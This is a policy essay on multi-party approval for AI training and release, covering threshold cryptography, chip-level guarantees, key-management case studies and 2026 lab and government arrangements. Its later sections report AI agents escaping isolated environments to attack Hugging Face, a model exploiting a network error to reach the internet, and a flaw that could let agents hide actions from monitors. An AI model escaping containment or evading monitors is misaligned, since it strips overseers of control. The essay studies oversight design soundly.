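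The parties can instead use a *multisignature*, in which each party has its own key and the machine checks whether those who signed form an authorising coalition. The machine can apply any rule, including one that counts objections, and the record shows who approved. If a party changes its key, someone has to update the list of keys inside the machine.

With a *threshold signature*, the parties hold shares of one key but never bring them together. Each party calculates with its own share and sends only the result. The results combine into one ordinary signature, which the machine checks against one public key. The parties can later issue new shares to a different group without changing the machine, as long as the former holders destroy their old shares. A basic threshold signature doesn't show which parties took part.

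Separate signatures seem the best choice for five institutions that are accountable for their decisions, because after an accident investigators will want to know which two auditors signed.

### Sharing the number 7

The running example can be worked by hand using arithmetic modulo 11. This uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and replaces any other result with its remainder after division by 11, so 18 becomes 7 and −7 becomes 4.

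Suppose the key is 7 and the rule is "D AND R AND at least two of A1, A2, A3". Benaloh and Leichter's method splits the key according to the structure of this formula. For an AND, a dealer splits the key into random parts that add up to it, using arithmetic modulo 11 in this example. The dealer picks 3 for D and 9 for R, which leaves 7 − 3 − 9 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, for the auditors.

No auditor receives the 6 itself. For "at least two of three" the dealer uses Shamir's threshold scheme, which here means choosing a random slope, say 4, and drawing the line 6 + 4x. The line starts at 6 when x = 0, and the auditors receive its values at 1, 2 and 3:

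- A1: 6 + 4 = 10
- A2: 6 + 8 = 14, which becomes 3
- A3: 6 + 12 = 18, which becomes 7

Suppose D, R, A1 and A2 approve. The line through A1's and A2's points has slope 3 − 10 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11. Going back one step from A1's point gives the auditors' part, 10 − 4 = 6. The key is then 3 + 9 + 6 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

A1 alone knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the auditors' part were 0, the slope would have to be 10. If the part were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on down to a part of 10 and a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible parts fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random from all eleven, so A1's share doesn't make any part more likely than another. (The dealer must allow a slope of 0. If the dealer rejected flat lines, A1 could rule out 10.)

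D, R and A1 together also learn nothing about the key. They know the key is 3 + 9 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11, plus the auditors' part, which could still be any of the eleven numbers. R and the three auditors know the key is 9 + 6 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11, plus D's part, which could also be any of the eleven. Benaloh and Leichter prove that, for every formula, no unauthorised coalition learns anything about the key. Their proof starts with the formula's smallest terms and works outwards.

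With eleven possible keys, anybody could simply try them all. Real keys typically have more than 70 digits, which makes guessing hopeless.

For an OR, the dealer gives each side a copy. If an appeal body can stand in for R, it receives the same number as R, which is 9. No points system can express that rule, but the key can enforce it with one number per party.

The key for halting a run follows the dual rule, "D OR R OR at least two of A1, A2, A3". If the halting key is 5, D and R each receive 5, and the auditors receive points on a line such as 5 + 3x (modulo 11), which gives A1, A2 and A3 the shares 8, 0 and 3, where 0 is a valid share.

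The dealer is a weak point because the dealer knows the whole key. The parties can do without one by generating the shares jointly, though the procedures are easy to get wrong.

#### Signing without rebuilding the key

Benaloh and Leichter note that if every party adds its share of one secret to its share of another, the results are shares of the sum of the two secrets. Threshold signatures can use this property.

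Schnorr signatures, which are widely used, include the number *mask + challenge × key*. The challenge is a public number that depends on the document, and the mask is a new random number that hides the key.

Suppose the challenge is 5 and the mask is 4, and that the parties share the mask under the same rule as the key. D, R, A1 and A2 each multiply their key share by 5 and add their mask share:

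| Party | Key share | Mask share | Result modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| A1 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The two auditors' results are both 6, so the line through them is flat and the auditors' part is also 6. Adding the three parts gives 5 + 6 + 6 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. Computing the answer directly from the mask and the key gives the same result, since 4 + 5 × 7 = 39, which is also 6 modulo 11. Nobody had to rebuild the key or the mask. Without the mask, the published number would be 5 × 7 = 35, or 2 modulo 11, and anyone could divide it by 5 modulo 11 to recover the key.

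#### How large the shares become

Csirmaz proves that the share of any party that matters to a rule must be at least as large as the secret. In the running example, every share is a single number from 0 to 10, so the shares are as small as possible.

Some rules need shares larger than the key. Benaloh and Leichter give an example with four parties, where A and B, B and C, or C and D can authorise. If every share were as small as the key, A's share would determine C's. A could then take C's place and rebuild the key with D, which the rule does not allow.

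Their method gives a party one share for each time it appears in the formula, so the number of shares depends on how the designer writes the rule. If the running example is written as three minimal coalitions joined by OR, D and R hold three shares each and the auditors hold two each, for a total of twelve, whereas the threshold version needs only five.

The number of shares per party can grow exponentially with the number of parties, but this hardly matters for a small panel. Under any monotone rule for ten parties, no party belongs to more than 126 minimal authorising coalitions, so even a formula that lists every such coalition gives each party at most 126 shares. At 32 bytes each, that is about 4 kilobytes. With forty parties, the limit rises to more than two terabytes per party. Separate signatures avoid the problem because each party needs only its own key.

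### Putting the check into AI chips

Checking the signatures is easy, but building a component that D cannot remove or alter is hard because D has the chips in its own building.

Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee with two parts. A *guarantee processor* monitors how an AI chip is used and can enforce a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and processor against tampering. Petrie and colleagues argue that states would trust such a device only if its design were fully open to inspection and it could resist tampering even by another state. They also say that several technical problems must be solved before it would be effective and secure enough.

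*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same series, compares ways to add the processor, from software changes to custom hardware, and discusses the trade-off between security and speed of deployment. A government that wanted approval rules soon would probably have to accept weaker protection at first.

The pieces are at very different stages:

| Stage | What belongs to it |
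|---|---|
| In use elsewhere | Signature checks; sealed devices that hold a key and require several people to activate it |
| Designed for AI chips | The guarantee processor and its enclosure; licences that several parties sign; joint control of rule updates |
| Assumed | That the enclosure resists a state; that the processor measures a run correctly; that D cannot get enough chips without it |

Ansari's review found no prototype, so these parts have not been tested together on AI chips. The assumptions also matter more than the cryptography, because even a perfect signature check would be of little use if D could buy unmodified chips.

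#### Signed licences

A *signed licence* records an approval in a form a chip can use. It would name the chips, the amount of computing they may do and its expiry date. The guarantee processor would check the signatures, deduct computing from the allowance as D uses it, and stop the run when the allowance is used up or the licence expires.

An allowance only needs a counter that D cannot reset. An expiry date also needs a clock that D cannot turn back, and the chip may have no trustworthy connection to the outside world. A designer who doubts the clock could issue small allowances, so that D needs a new licence after using up each one. This is similar to the periodic renewal described earlier, except that the next approval is due after a set amount of computing rather than on a set date.

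#### Who can change the rule

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the guarantee processor could accept only updates that the appropriate stakeholders have approved. The choice of stakeholders matters as much as the approval rule, because a coalition that can change the rule can then authorise a run under the new one.

Suppose the chips' manufacturer, M, can sign updates alone. M could install a rule that requires only D's signature, so D and M could start the run without R or any auditor. The real rule is therefore:

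D AND (M OR (R AND at least two of A1, A2, A3))

Its dual shows who can block:

D OR (M AND (R OR at least two of A1, A2, A3))

R has lost its veto, although the approval rule still requires R's signature. It can now block only if M also refuses.

Requiring D, R and two auditors to approve every update closes this route, but R could then also block an urgent security repair. A designer might let M install certain repairs alone, but that would work only if the processor could reliably distinguish a repair from a change to the approval rule. That seems hard to guarantee, since both are changes to its software. It is probably safer to require the full coalition and have the parties agree in advance to review repairs quickly.

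### Four systems with shared keys

Several organisations already use joint approval to protect money, votes or the internet's address system. The written rules in four well-documented cases gave the parties these powers:

| System | Written rule | Smallest coalition that could authorise | Smallest coalition that could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin bridge, March 2022 | 5 of 9 keys | Any five | Any five |
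| Bybit wallet, February 2025 | 3 of 6 signers | Any three | Any four |
| Cryptologists' election, 2025 | 3 of 3 trustees | All three | Any one |
| DNS root key, at one site | 3 of 7 officers, with the operator's staff | Three officers and the staff | Five officers, or the staff |

#### The Ronin bridge

Ronin is a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity, and its bridge moves money to and from Ethereum. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the validators, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran another.

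On 23 March 2022, an attacker who had gained control of those five keys withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) put the loss at about $600 million.

A withdrawal needed five signatures, and Sky Mavis held four keys. In November 2021, Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf, to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the fifth signature.

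The permission let Sky Mavis authorise alone, but it still could not block alone, because Axie DAO and the other four validators had five keys between them. The rule in practice was therefore no longer proper, although nobody had voted for that change and the written rule was still five of nine.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators were falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft, Ronin raised it to eight. Any two validators could then block a withdrawal, so two slow ones would be enough to delay every withdrawal.

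Ronin also blamed the small number of validators, and its *Back to Building* reports an increase to 11, with a target of 21 within three months. The small number seems to be only part of the problem. One firm held four keys and an old permission for a fifth, so compromising that firm was enough. If the nine validators had had independent operators, an attacker would have had to compromise five organisations.

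The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. An approval scheme for AI should send every party a record of each run that starts, so that R can notice a run it never signed.

#### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves took $1.46 billion in ether from a wallet of Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange, as Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports. The transaction that enabled the theft had valid signatures from three of six signers. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) presumes that all six were Bybit employees.

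According to NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, the signers saw what looked like a routine internal transfer but were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the attackers had compromised another company's signing platform, which produced the display.

The cryptographic check worked, because three authorised people had signed the request the system received. Requiring all six signatures would probably not have helped if all six people used the same display. The platform had no vote under the written rule, but whoever controlled its display could determine what the signers approved.

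The other three signers could not have blocked the transaction, since blocking took four. They also had almost no time to react. Curvegrid reports that the attackers emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, about two and a half minutes at Ethereum's normal pace. A waiting period would have given someone a chance to notice only if they had another way to see the real request.

D could gain the same power over its approvers if R and the auditors read a run's description on a website that D operates. To protect themselves, they can calculate a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the description, on their own equipment and confirm that it matches both the file they have read and the request that the chips will check. This works best if R and the auditors get their software from different suppliers.

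#### A lost election key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had the opposite problem in 2025, when nobody could open the results of its election for directors and officers. Turner, in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that decrypting the results required all three trustees, so that no two of them could collude. One trustee lost a private key and could not recover it.

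Each trustee had a veto, so the loss of one key blocked decryption without anyone intending it. The association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December. This time any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result, and they had clearer written procedures.

Schneier (2025) reported the new threshold in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, and several readers objected that it let two trustees collude, which the old rule had prevented. One suggested requiring three of five trustees. By the earlier condition on colluders and absentees, guarding against two colluders and one lost key takes only four trustees, with a threshold of three.

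Suppose each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing the key before the count, independently of the others. The rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Trustees who could decrypt the votes together | Chance that nobody can decrypt the result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 5.9 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.008 |

A fourth trustee would have removed most of the risk without making collusion easier. The association may have kept three because its bylaws gave the role to a three-person committee.

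In the running example, if one auditor loses its key, the loss is harmless as long as the other two still have theirs. If R loses its key, no run can start. If updates also need R's signature, nobody can install a replacement key, and the chips stay locked permanently.

R can reduce the risk by dividing its key among three officials, any two of whom can sign. The designer could also let another body, such as a court, replace R's key. But a court that can appoint a new key holder can stand in for R, like the appeal body in the earlier amendment, so the designer has to check that power against the list of forbidden coalitions.

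#### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010, its operators have used a root key to sign the data at the top of the system, so other computers can check that an address is genuine. A forged signature could mislead computers across much of the internet, and a missing one could make many sites unreachable.

Devices at two sites in the United States hold the key. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the participants, they never connect to a network and can destroy the key if someone tampers with them. Each site has seven outside officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate a device. No officer may be affiliated with the operator, its parent organisation ICANN, or Verisign, which manages the next key down. IANA's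 *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen officers from thirteen countries.

Three officers cannot use the key without the operator, because the devices stay inside its buildings and, under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), its staff hold a second key to each officer's safe deposit box. The staff can therefore block use of the key at either site. For the officers to block it at both sites, five would have to refuse at each, ten in all.

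The protection comes more from these physical arrangements than from secrecy. The officers' cards all have the same PIN, which is printed in the policy.

Seven other people hold shares of a second key, which protects the backups, and five of them are needed to recover it. It makes sense to set the higher threshold for recovery, because recovery should almost never happen and could expose everything, whereas activation happens several times a year and has to tolerate absences. An approval scheme for AI could likewise set one threshold for ordinary runs and a higher one for replacing keys.

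The operator also prepares for lost shares. Each share holder must prove once a year that the share still exists, and the policy requires written procedures for the loss of two or more shares. Losing two leaves five, which is just enough. In April 2024, the operator replaced two share holders and issued new cards to the group.

The 58 numbered ceremonies in IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, from June 2010 to July 2025, provided signatures for all 62 quarters from the third quarter of 2010 to the end of 2025. There were fewer ceremonies than quarters because those in April 2020 and February 2021, during the pandemic, each covered three quarters. The policy allows the operator to sign further ahead when it has reason to fear that a later ceremony may fail. Signing ahead kept the system running, but for the extra months the officers could no longer block by staying away.

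The operators can also replace the root key. They used the first one from July 2010 to October 2018, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. The next replacement is due on 11 October 2026. Computers first received the new key in January 2025, 21 months before the change, and ICANN reported that more than 95 per cent of the address-lookup servers that send it data already recognised it. AI chips would need a similar overlap between old and new keys, or replacing a key could lock every chip that had missed the update.

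This is strong evidence that institutions can manage a shared key for many years, but weaker evidence of how they would handle a disputed decision. The officers confirm that the staff follow a published script, and the data to be signed is of the same kind each quarter. R and the auditors would have to judge a new model each time, while D pressed them to sign.

### What a signature does not prove

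A valid signature proves that somebody signed a particular document with a particular private key, but not that the official who should control the key agreed to the document or understood it.

A valid signature is weak evidence of independent judgement. If A2 copies A1's conclusions and signs, the chips receive two valid signatures, just as they would if both auditors had tested the model. The rule could require each auditor to publish a signed hash of its report before seeing anybody else's. Inspectors could later check that the reports existed separately and that nobody had altered them. They would still have to read the reports to find out whether A2 had done any serious testing.

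The signatures also cannot show that the computers did what the parties approved. If the description limits computing and names a set of training data, D could still exceed the limit or use other data after the start, unless something monitors the run. A guarantee processor could monitor it and sign a report of what it measured. But the key used to sign that report would be inside a device in D's building, so the report would be only as reliable as the enclosure around the key.

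A processor can count operations and compare the training data's hash with the one in the description, but it cannot determine whether the finished model will be dangerous, and neither can zero-knowledge proofs. R and the auditors can make the release depend on a second approval, given after they have tested the model, but the signatures will again show only that they signed.

Inspectors therefore still have to find out whether D has large computers without the component, who really holds each key, and whether an old permission lets one party sign for another.

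## Approval arrangements for AI training and release today

In the United States and Europe, an AI developer can still start a training run or release a model without approval from anyone outside the company. Most arrangements in place by early December 2026 either divide the decision among people inside the developer or let a government act after the developer has decided.

### Who can release an OpenAI model

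Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model with "High" capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. Three bodies take part in the decision:

- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.
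- OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or somebody the chief executive has chosen, makes the final decision.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, since under the policy the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership alone is therefore an authorising coalition, and the advisory group is a dummy. The group may still influence decisions, because OpenAI documents its reasoning and employees can ask for a summary.

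If it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the group makes the final decision, and a model outside the policy needs no review. This power looks stronger than the group's others, but leadership also has the last word on changes to the policy, so it could take the power away.

The board can step in after leadership has decided. Its right to "reverse a decision" is not limited to approvals, so on a literal reading it could also order a release that the chief executive had refused. Leadership's decisions would then stand unless the board chose to reverse them.

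#### The agreements with two attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an update by advocates who call the restructuring a major loss for the public, goes through each concession.

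Under these agreements, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it can require measures that reduce risk, including halting a release.

If the committee does not act, a release must wait if it requires the committee's approval, but can go ahead if the committee only has the power to halt it. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count as matters of safety and security.

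The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions before a "final review" had delayed models on many other occasions. This suggests that releases wait for the committee in practice, so it probably comes close to holding a veto. Its questions seem to work like the second request in American merger review. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, so the committee's power has not been tested against opposition from leadership.

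The release rule is then "leadership AND the committee", though the two are not fully independent. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second such director. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff.

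The attorneys general have no vote on models, but the nonprofit must give them 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its special rights over the company's board. This would give them time to act before the veto passed to somebody else.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document did not include the committee's power to stop a release. Anyone who read only the framework would conclude that leadership can authorise a release unless the whole board reverses it. This is the problem with keeping two lists discussed earlier, but here the lists are in different documents and one is not public.

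### Vetoes over a training run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Under the proposal, a run at the frontier should continue only if there is structured safety documentation, ideally a *safety case*, which is an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

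Under OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers should review the safety case for a training run, and each should be able to veto the run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. With those three reviewers, the only coalition that can authorise the run is all three together, and any one of them can block it.

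If each reviewer misjudged 10 per cent of runs independently, all three would approve only 0.1 per cent of dangerous runs, but at least one would block 27 per cent of safe ones. The reviewers are probably not equally strict, because the research manager is also in charge of the run and presumably wants it to happen. If that manager always approved, the other two would let through 1 per cent of dangerous runs. To counter this, OpenAI holds such managers responsible for the safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. That should help, but a manager may still fear a missed deadline more than an unlikely accident.

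A more serious weakness is that all three reviewers work for the chief executive. The Preparedness Framework gives leadership "all final decisions", and if this includes overruling or replacing a reviewer, the real rule is:

Leadership OR (research manager AND head of safety AND chief scientist)

Its dual shows who can block:

Leadership AND (research manager OR head of safety OR chief scientist)

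No reviewer can then stop a run that leadership wants. The regulator in the running example lost its veto the same way when the chips' manufacturer could change the rule alone. OpenAI could make the vetoes binding by requiring the nonprofit's committee to agree before anyone overrules or dismisses a reviewer.

OpenAI described the guidelines as early and expected to change them, although 凤凰网 reported that the company had begun applying them. The Indian Express noted that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

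#### Three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also covers the later stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by the public.

Separate approval for each stage would make sense because the danger differs between stages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that models in training no longer have live internet access, whereas a model in use by staff may reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Moving a model from training to internal use can therefore be a high-risk action even if no customer ever sees it. In the running example, R and the auditors would want to sign again at that point, since they approved the training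 run on the basis that the model was contained.

### Alerts and automatic pauses

OpenAI also has rules for stopping a training run at short notice, because a run can become dangerous long after reviewers approve it. These rules changed between August and November.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes automated monitors that watch models in training. If the monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are "expected to pause the activity".

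Under this version, a person has to pause the run, so it continues if nobody answers the page. Under the September guidelines, the run should instead pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within the time limit.

Acknowledging an alert still only shows that somebody has seen it, so an engineer could acknowledge it, start investigating and leave the model running for hours. It would be safer to combine the two versions, so that the run pauses after 30 minutes unless somebody has explicitly cleared the alert.

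The rule should also specify who can clear a run to continue. If any one of the three teams can, the research team could keep its own run going while the other two were still worried. If all three must agree, any one of them can stop the run, which does little harm if the pause is short.

By November OpenAI had made some stops fully automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that research work now stops if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI has also built a central "Control Room", which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. IT之家 adds that this control is part of the infrastructure the models run on, so it does not depend on each project having its own off switch.

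If OpenAI treated the Control Room like the halting key described earlier, the September guidelines would let the research manager, the head of safety and the chief scientist each use it alone.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its own work several times in 2026. In July, agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August.

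On 20 September a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October.

In the running example's terms, D used its own veto. These pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes do so to its own detriment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that the autumn pause put it at a disadvantage while it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

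The weeks before the Hugging Face attack show the limits of a veto that only the developer holds. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The company could have stopped the work at either point, but the people deciding did not see a good enough reason to do so.

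If restarting on 7 July had required an outside auditor's signature, OpenAI would have had to explain the crash to someone with no deadline to meet, though the auditor might have made the same mistake.

No outsider had to approve the restart in October either. Training had been running again for three weeks when METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, announced on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

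#### A ban that leadership can lift

One rule in the Preparedness Framework seems to bind OpenAI's leadership. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt its development until the company has specified the safeguards and security controls required at that level. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it later confirmed this. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI then prepared Astra's release without adding those safeguards to the framework.

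OpenAI had described stricter isolation and monitoring for Astra in August, and it promised to revise the framework. Whether that was enough depends on what "specified" means. Leadership has the final say on the framework, so it could end the halt by adopting a standard it chose itself. A rule that bars anyone from authorising an action until a standard exists is therefore only as strict as the rule for adopting the standard.

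### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, gave the main decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. They had to decide together whether the safeguards were sufficient, so either could block. They then had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of the company's directors.

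The Trust therefore learned of a decision before it took effect but had no vote on it. It could influence later decisions by choosing different directors, who could in turn replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a training run. The scaling officer's veto has the same weakness as the vetoes at OpenAI if the chief executive can appoint a different officer.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company could release a model that had reached a "critical capability level" only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate. The framework named several internal councils as examples but did not specify which council had to approve or how its members voted. An internal body could therefore block a release, but outsiders cannot tell how many people had to agree to approve one.

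### Auditors and evaluators who can only report

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment
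- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

The auditor assesses the controls but does not decide whether a run may start or whether a model is fit for release. The board committee might be able to block a release, if ensuring that problems are fixed includes holding it back. Each company can decide whether the committee has that power, and the committee is part of the company either way.

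The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* stresses that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could therefore ignore them or leave the arrangement.

The White House set dates after a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a statement in which the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the same day. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have agreed standards to audit against. The companies will also choose and presumably pay the auditors, which is why the designer in the running example barred D and the three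 auditors from authorising a run together.

#### The embedded evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would work with its internal models and data. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
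| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four get evidence that outsiders seldom see, and they can publish at least some of what they find. The announced terms do not give any of them a vote on whether a training run continues or a model goes on sale, so none of them can block either.

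Even the evaluators' ability to report depends partly on OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases the company approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also ask for confidential material to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

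In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that someone with such limits would hardly count as an employee. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

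Giving evaluators a vote would probably improve their access more than another promise would. An auditor whose signature D needs can refuse to sign until it has seen the evidence, so D has a reason to provide it. An evaluator that can only publish has less leverage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Using that right may embarrass OpenAI, but it doesn't delay training or release.

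A vote would also make it more important for someone other than OpenAI to choose the voters, for the same reason that D should not decide which auditors are eligible.

The evaluators would also need more time. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The investigation was useful, but it would be a poor basis for approving the start of a run. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closer to the decision itself because it is meant to cover how OpenAI uses test results when deciding on a release.

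### What governments can stop

Most Western arrangements let a government intervene only *after* the developer has acted, or give it no blocking power at all.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. Neither institute can block a release under such an agreement, and the developer can stop submitting models.

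The European Union has a stronger power to intervene. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model large enough to pose a "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission but does not have to wait for approval. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

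The Commission can therefore block a model only by objecting to it, mainly after it is on the market. Its power is limited to Europe. A developer could withdraw a model there and continue to sell it elsewhere, or use it internally to build the next one. A recall also could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and penalises them if they break their own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither law makes a developer wait for the state's approval, so the developer (D) alone authorises the training run or the release.

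Penalising developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's and the EU's requirements. According to Not For Private Gain, it leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to stop developing a model at the Critical level, and it makes outside testing optional. OpenAI says in its announcement (2026) that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. But California can penalise OpenAI only for breaching the narrower *Frontier Governance Framework*.

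A court can also intervene afterwards. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As in merger law, the government has to persuade a court first. If the state wins, a judge might impose conditions on the company's future work.

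China comes closest to requiring approval in advance. Since 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China decides which services may launch, so the rule is "developer AND regulator". The rule applies to public release and largely concerns political content. Companies do not need this approval to train a model or use it internally.

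### Proposals for approval in advance

Several American proposals would have required a regulator's approval before the developer acts. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill under which developers of the most capable systems would need a federal permit. This is again the two-party rule, in which the developer (D) and the regulator (R) each hold a veto.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing programme. But unless the agency running it can also refuse permission based on the results, a developer that supplies everything the agency asks for could release the model whatever the tests find.

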